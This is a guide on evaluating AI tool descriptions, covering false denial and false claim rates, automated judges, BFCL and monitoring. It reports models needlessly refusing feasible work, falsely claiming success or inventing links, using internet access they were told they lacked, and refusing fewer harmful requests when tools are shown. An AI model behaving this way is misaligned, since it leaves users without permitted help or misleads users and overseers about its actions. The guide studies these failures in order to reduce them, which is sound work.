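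Understating what a tool can do doesn't make a deployment safer, because the tool still works. Anthropic's security tests, in which models were wrongly told they had no internet access, show that a model can use an ability it has been told it lacks. An operator who doesn't trust a tool should switch it off and use the deployment's settings to generate the notice that it's unavailable.

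## Testing descriptions before and after release

An accurate description may still not work as its developer intended. One model may interpret it correctly while another refuses half the requests it covers. The developer therefore has to check that each sentence in the description is true and also test the model's responses to users.

### A test in four steps

The developer starts by finding out what the deployment can do, and the way to do that is to use it. Reading the code isn't enough, because permissions and the interface also affect what a user gets. For the longer `run_python` definition in the previous section, the checks might look like this:

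| Claim in the description | Check |
|---|---|
| Returns whatever the code prints | Print a known string and compare |
| Each file saved to `/outputs` appears as a download button | Save a file, open the reply in an automated browser, click the button and compare the two files |
| The file lasts 24 hours | Click the button again after 23 hours and after 25 |
| The code has no internet access | Request a known website from inside the sandbox |

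The developer should also try things the description doesn't mention, since a list drawn only from the text would repeat its omissions.

The next step is to write test requests, both feasible ones, which the deployment can fulfil for the user who makes them, and infeasible ones, which it can't. Some should name the feature ("Add this to my calendar") and others only the outcome ("Don't let me forget the dentist on Tuesday"). The most informative infeasible requests are near misses, such as a request for an open-ended weekly appointment when the calendar tool creates only single events.

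A request is feasible if the model can produce the requested outcome with the tools it has. "Physio every Monday in May" is feasible even without a function for creating repeating events, because the model can create four or five single ones. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to act, checks for such workarounds when a function is missing. It replays the model's calls in a sandbox and compares the final state with the one the missing function would have produced.

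The developer then runs every request with the old description and again with the new one, keeping the model version, tools, tool order and settings the same. Each run needs a new conversation so that an earlier denial can't influence the reply. In a separate batch, the developer can include an earlier denial in the history to test whether the model recovers from it.

Finally, the developer keeps the request's wording the same and removes or breaks a tool needed to fulfill it. The request becomes infeasible, so a model can't do well just by recognizing which requests sound impossible. Deleting a tool's definition also changes the prompt, so one version of this test should leave the definition in place and make the calls fail. The developer can vary the failure, using a timeout, an empty result and an administrator's block, because each calls for a different reply.

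### Two rates and a control

Two rates summarize the results:

$$\text{false denial rate} = \frac{\text{feasible requests that the model said it could not fulfil}}{\text{all feasible requests}}$$

$$\text{false claim rate} = \frac{\text{infeasible requests that the model claimed to have fulfilled}}{\text{all infeasible requests}}$$

An invented link counts as a claim, and so does a promise to deliver something later that nothing in the deployment will deliver.

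A developer who tracks only the false claim rate or only the false denial rate can improve it by making the other worse. A model that answers every request with "I can't do that" has a false claim rate of zero and a false denial rate of 100%. A model that always answers "Done" has the opposite results. Changes to a description often move a model toward one of these extremes, so the developer needs both rates to tell whether the model has become more accurate or only more confident.

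Neither rate includes false claims about requests the model could have carried out, such as saying it saved an event when it never called the calendar. The developer should count these claims separately, because the tool description may not be the cause.

The set also needs general questions that the model can answer from memory, run once with the tools and once without. Without the no-tool run, a developer who sees a wrong or missing answer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is treating the tool list as a limit on what it can answer. Paturi and colleagues used this control to show that an unneeded tool suppressed answers the models knew. They recommend it for evaluations of models with tools, and found no such control in the benchmarks they reviewed.

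### A worked example with 400 requests

Suppose a company's assistant has a calendar tool whose old description reads "Writes to the event store." The new one reads "Creates, moves and cancels events in the user's calendar and invites guests." The tool can't create repeating events, book rooms or change other people's calendars. The developer writes 200 feasible and 200 infeasible requests and runs each one once with each description. These are constructed results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

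| | Old description | New description | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials | 46 of 200 | 6 of 200 | |
| False denial rate | 23.0% (17.7 to 29.3) | 3.0% (1.4 to 6.4) | −20.0 (−26.3 to −13.7) |
| False claims | 4 of 200 | 14 of 200 | |
| False claim rate | 2.0% (0.8 to 5.0) | 7.0% (4.2 to 11.4) | +5.0 (+1.0 to +9.0) |

The intervals for single rates use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when a count is small. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

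$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the change from $\hat p_1$ to $\hat p_2$, an approximate interval is

$$(\hat p_2 - \hat p_1) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

The drop in false denials is far too large to be chance. The rise in false claims is less certain, but each request ran with both descriptions, so the developer can check it more closely. If the four requests that produced false claims with the old description also produced them with the new one, ten requests got worse and none got better, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. If none of the four did, 14 got worse and four got better, and the p-value is 0.03. Either way, the new description probably makes the model produce more false claims.

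Should the company release it? Total errors fall from 50 to 20, but that sum treats the two errors as equally harmful and assumes that half of real requests are infeasible. Let $f$ be the share of real requests that are feasible, and let $k$ be how many times worse a false claim is than a false denial. The new description does less harm if

$$0.20\,f > 0.05\,(1-f)\,k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < \frac{4f}{1-f}$$

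If half of real requests are feasible, the new description is better as long as a false claim is less than four times as bad as a false denial. If 90% are feasible, it is better as long as a false claim is less than 36 times as bad. Using the least favorable end of each change's interval lowers these limits to about 1.5 and 14 times.

The new description is probably better than the old one for a calendar whose users mostly ask for ordinary appointments, but it may well be worse for an assistant that moves money. Before choosing between them, the company can read the 14 false claims. Suppose that in ten of them, the model created one event but reported a weekly series. The developer can add "Does not create repeating events" to the description and run the test again. The new run should include fresh requests, because the developer used the old ones to make the edit.

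A smaller set would have missed this problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends starting with about 20 test requests because early changes can raise success from 30% to 80%, an effect large enough to detect with 20 requests. But with 20 infeasible requests, the developer in this example would expect 0.4 false claims from the old description and 1.4 from the new one.

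If a test finds no false claims, the true rate may still be above zero. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, Akash and Gupta recorded no calls to nonexistent tools among 2,599 calls by five Claude models, and reported a 95% upper bound of 0.115%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. For 200 infeasible requests with no false claims, this method gives a bound of 1.5%.

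### Labeling the replies

The rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. "I can't" may refer to an inability, a rule or a temporary fault, and a developer who counts all three together can't tell what to fix.

| Label | Example reply | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I don't have access to your calendar." | A false denial if the calendar was on and working |
| Policy refusal | "I'm not allowed to share a colleague's schedule." | Separately, after checking that the rule exists |
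| Temporary failure | "The calendar isn't responding right now." | A false denial if no call failed |
| Claimed success | "Done, it's in your calendar." | A false claim if the request was infeasible |
| Substitute | "Here's a draft you can paste in." | Separately, as a missed tool if the request was feasible |
| Question | "What time is the appointment?" | Not yet, since the test should answer and continue |

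The label for each denial should also record whether the stated reason was true. If an administrator has switched the calendar off, a model that says "This product has no calendar" correctly implies that the event won't appear but gives the wrong reason.

Another reason to label policy refusals separately is that a developer who counts them as denials could mistake a drop in safety for a gain in helpfulness. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that all eight models they tested refused fewer harmful requests when shown the relevant tool definitions.

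### How automated judges err

Reading 800 replies takes a person a day or more, so developers often have another language model, called a judge, label them. To label them well, the judge needs the request, the reply, a record of what the deployment could do and a log of the calls. Without the log, it can't distinguish a real calendar event from an invented one. Ordinary code is more reliable than a judge for checking actions, because it can look up the event in the test calendar.

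A judge's small error rate matters most when the behavior is rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies to the infeasible requests in the worked example, the count of false claims would appear to rise from about 14 to about 23, instead of from 4 to 14. The rate would seem to increase by about two thirds when it had more than tripled. A person can avoid this by reading every flagged reply, plus a sample of the others to estimate what the judge missed.

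Judges can also be too strict. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns against checks that reject correct replies over formatting, punctuation or valid alternative phrasing. For example, a judge that requires the exact words "I don't have that tool" might fail a model that said the same thing differently.

A judge model may favor models related to it. Three of the six models in Paturi and colleagues' study came from the same family as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The risk of bias was probably small, because checking for a single correct answer requires less subjective judgment than comparing two essays. It would be larger if the judge had to decide whether a refusal was helpful.

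When evaluating its research agents, Anthropic tried separate model judges for different qualities but found that one judge with one prompt agreed best with people. Human testers still caught problems that the automated tests missed, such as the agents' preference for low-quality websites that ranked well in searches.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard covers

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used public test of whether models call functions correctly, including whether they can abstain. Two parts of the test are relevant to false denials and false claims.

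In the irrelevance cases, the model has one or more functions that don't fit the request, and it passes if it makes no call. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists 240 of these cases and another 882 from the leaderboard's user-contributed set. The text of the reply isn't scored, so a model that makes no call passes whether it answers the question correctly, says it can't help or invents a result in prose.

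A model can also pass an irrelevance test because it can hardly use tools. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that models which can almost never call tools score very well on irrelevance, and advises treating those scores as outliers. The irrelevance score alone would not reveal this problem, but BFCL's other categories would, because they require calls.

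The missing-function cases are closer to a real deployment. BFCL has 200 of them, and each is a conversation with simulated services such as a file system or a travel site. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a study of how BFCL scores these conversations, each includes a turn in which the model should make no call because the function it needs is missing. On other turns, the checker compares the state of the services with a reference and looks for the expected function results. The user's messages follow a fixed script, so nobody answers if the model asks a question. Asking counts as making no call, so it passes when the needed function is missing and fails when the reference solution calls a function.

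*Asking Earns Nothing* compares conversations in which a function is missing with matched conversations in which it is present. On 116 pairs, seven models made the right decision between 65.5% (gemma-4-E4B-it) and 79.7% (gpt-5.4) of the time. The published percentages are consistent with two decisions per pair, so a model that always called the function, or never did, would score 50%. All seven did worse when a function was missing than when the user had left out a value. The paired design is also sensible for product tests, because it penalizes both overcaution and overconfidence.

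Other researchers also check the model's explanation. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a conversation with a missing function succeeds only if it passes BFCL's checks and a judge finds that the model clearly explained the limitation. The judge in *UniACE* (2026) passes a model that states the limitation, finds a valid workaround, declines with a reason or completes what it can. It fails a model that pretends to call the tool, uses an unrelated one or gives no explanation. The judge's score is only 1 or 0, but a developer would do better to record which of these behaviors occurred, since a pretended call and a missing explanation need different fixes.

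How well a model appears to have learned to decline infeasible requests depends on which requests are used to test it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports training a small model on examples in which the right tool was absent and the model should decline. This didn't help on BFCL's irrelevance cases, where a function with a plausible name is always present. The model correctly declined 66.4% of the user-contributed cases, down from 74.4% before the training. Training on near misses, in which a tool matched the topic but not the task, raised its irrelevance score from 75.0% to 89.6%. A developer who tests only with the first kind of example may therefore miss failures that near misses would reveal.

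BFCL compares models on a fixed set of descriptions, so even with a better judge it wouldn't test a product's own. None of the 128 function descriptions in its multi-turn cases states that a call deletes, sends or pays for something. BFCL also has no interface, so it can't reveal that a download link doesn't open.

### Prompt sets and trigger tests

Two published procedures test a developer's own tool descriptions. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers who connect tools to ChatGPT, recommends a "golden prompt set" with three kinds of request. Direct prompts name the product, indirect prompts describe the desired outcome without naming the product, and negative prompts are requests that another tool should handle. The developer writes down the expected behavior for each prompt, runs the prompts in ChatGPT's developer mode and records which tool the model chose, what arguments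 it passed and whether the tool's display appeared.

Under OpenAI's procedure, developers track precision, which is whether the right tool ran, and recall, which is whether it ran when it should have. They change one field at a time, log each revision with its results, and fix errors on negative prompts before trying to raise recall. They also record whether the display appeared, which is useful because it can catch a mismatch between a tool and its interface. But the procedure doesn't include labeling the reply, so when the model doesn't call the tool, the log doesn't show whether it denied having the ability or asked a sensible question.

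Test results can depend on which program the developer runs the prompts in. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that an app worked in ChatGPT when users named it, but rarely when they wrote something like "I want to book a trip". The same requests worked in a third-party testing program. This is one user's report and doesn't establish the cause, but the two programs may well have given the model different instructions or different competing tools.

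The other procedure tests skills, which are sets of instructions that a model loads when a task matches their description. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* recommends about 20 test requests, split roughly evenly between those that should load the skill and those that shouldn't. The requests should vary in formality, detail and complexity, and include file names, typos and personal context, as real messages do. For a skill that analyzes CSV files (plain-text tables), a request to update formulas in an Excel budget is a good example of one that shouldn't load the skill, because it also involves a spreadsheet but needs a different skill. "What's the weather today?" is a poor example because no reasonable description would cause the skill to load for it.

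The developer runs each request three times. A request that should load the skill passes if the model loads it in more than half of the runs, and one that shouldn't passes if the model loads it in fewer than half. The developer uses about 60% of the requests to guide revisions and the other 40% only to check whether an improvement carries over. The developer makes up to about five revisions, keeps the version that did best on the second group, and then tries it on five to ten new requests.

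A pass is weaker than it sounds. If the true chance of loading the skill for some request is $q$, the chance of passing is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

With $q = 0.6$, the request passes about 65% of the time, even though the skill fails to load for two users in five. The raw loading rate is therefore more informative than the number of passes. With 20 requests, the second group has only eight, so a single request changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing the best of several versions will then favor those that scored well by chance. Testing on new requests at the end guards against this, but ten requests can reveal only a large problem.

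Anthropic's skill-creator automates the procedure. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering on five of six public skills, but doesn't give the rates or the number of requests. The program can also compare two versions of a skill, or results with and without the skill, using a judge that isn't told which is which. The second comparison works like a no-tool control, showing whether the model needed the skill.

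Trigger tests measure whether the model loads a tool, not whether it then tells the user the truth. With little extra work, a developer can also test truthfulness by saving the replies and labeling those from failed runs as truthful or not.

### Rewriting descriptions from failures

A language model can also revise tool descriptions. Anthropic built an agent that takes a faulty MCP tool, tries to use it dozens of times and rewrites the description to prevent the failures it encountered. Later agents with the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time. Anthropic attributes this to the agents avoiding most mistakes, but doesn't give the number of tools or tasks. The shorter time also doesn't show that false denials became less frequent, because an agent that gives up early finishes sooner too.

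In a later project, Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Code the transcripts of test runs and had it improve the company's internal tools. Anthropic reports that the improved tools beat versions written by its own researchers on requests held back from the process. Claude could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions, so the gain can't be attributed to better descriptions alone.

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that a success rate would miss. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, it noticed that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results, and fixed this by improving the tool's description. A count of missed or failed calls would not have caught the problem, because the search ran every time.

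Hasan and colleagues tested automatically rewritten descriptions and also built a router for switching between versions of a description while an application is running, without changing the server. An operator who depends on third-party servers could use a similar router to test a rewrite before asking the server's author to adopt it.

The main risk of automated rewriting is overfitting, where a new description improves results only on the test requests. For example, if the model fails on "put my costs in a grid", a rewriting program may add "grid" to the spreadsheet tool's description. Agent Skills advises against adding keywords from failed requests and recommends finding the general idea behind them. In this example, the general idea is that users may describe a spreadsheet without naming it.

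A program that rewrites descriptions only to increase calls may also produce exaggerated ones. Assertive wording greatly increased a tool's use in Faghih and colleagues' experiments, so "Use whenever possible" could score higher than an accurate description. Agent Skills guidance recommends descriptions that are somewhat "pushy". Near-miss requests discourage the worst exaggeration, but they don't catch every false sentence. If the new description falsely adds "Also exports to PDF" and no test request involves a PDF, the score won't change. Each capability claimed in a rewritten description therefore has to be checked by running the tool, and a higher rate of false claims has to lower the program's score.

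### Comparing the text with the code

Developers can rerun the checks from the first step whenever the code changes and block the release if any check fails. In the earlier bank assistant example, a test that requested a different customer's account and expected a refusal would have failed the day a colleague moved the access check, before any user saw another customer's spending.

Some claims, such as when to use one tool instead of another, are hard to turn into a test. For these, a language model can compare the description with the code and list contradictions, as one did in Wang and colleagues' survey. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code to keep many descriptions consistent with their code after a change. Neither source reports how often the model is right, so its list is best used to decide what a person should read. A simpler rule, which doesn't require a model, is that a reviewer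 has to confirm a description is still true whenever someone changes the tool's code but not the description.

Platforms can check descriptions too. OpenAI requires tool descriptions in ChatGPT apps to match what the tools do, and may reject an app whose description is unclear or incomplete. It also forbids text meant to make the model prefer one app over another, including names such as `pick_me` and `best`. These rules address the pressure on competing developers to overstate what their tools do, at least for apps that go through review.

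### When the model changes

An unchanged tool description can pass tests with one model and fail with the next, as Ronacher found when newer Claude models used Pi's edit tool.

Old workarounds can also become harmful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) observes that assumptions in the software around a model about what the model can't do "grow stale" as models improve. A line such as "Do not attempt calculations without the calculator" may have prevented errors two years ago but may now cause only needless calls or refusals.

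Before switching models, a developer can run the full set of tests with the new model and the current text. If the results get worse, rerunning the tests without the older workarounds will show whether they are the cause. Anthropic also suggests testing a new model without a skill, because the skill may no longer be necessary if the model passes.

### Monitoring live conversations

After release, the developer no longer knows in advance which requests are feasible. The host application can recover some of this information by recording the state of each capability alongside the reply. Here is a constructed record:

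```
reply: "I don't have access to your calendar."
calendar setting: on
calendar service: working
tool searches: 0
calendar calls: 0
```

This is almost certainly a false denial. If the calendar is a deferred tool, the model never searched for it, so a rule about searching may help. If the record instead showed one search and no results, the developer should check the description's wording.

An automated search for "I can't", "I don't have access" and similar phrases will find many of these replies. It will also find correct denials and policy refusals, which the recorded settings can help to separate. It will miss replies where the model wrote a draft instead of using the tool. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the remaining replies. If the model overlooked a tool in three of 300, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%.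 Among 50,000 replies, that would be about 170 to 1,450 cases.

Users also give useful signals. If a user repeats a request after a denial and the model then fulfils it, the denial was probably false, unless the user changed a setting in between. Anthropic says users reported that its research agents weren't "finding obvious information". The company couldn't tell whether poor queries, bad sources or failed tools were to blame until it recorded each step the agents took. To protect users' privacy, it monitors patterns in the agents' decisions but not the contents of individual conversations. An operator with the same policy could store the label, settings and tool calls, and discard the text.

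Tool logs can reveal a poor description even when no one complains. OpenAI recommends reviewing them every week, because a sudden rise in calls to the wrong tool often means the descriptions no longer fit. It also recommends rerunning the prompt set from time to time, especially after adding a tool. In an illustrative scenario from Hasan and colleagues, a finance assistant answers questions about a single month by fetching several years of prices, because the tool's description doesn't properly name the date range parameters. The signs are slow replies, rising costs and very large results.

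To diagnose dead links, the host can record every link it displays, every click and whether the download succeeded. If a link fails and no file was ever made for it, that suggests the model invented the link. Failures that begin a fixed time after the file was made suggest that the link expired. If downloads fail across many conversations right after an interface update, the developer should check the interface before editing any description.
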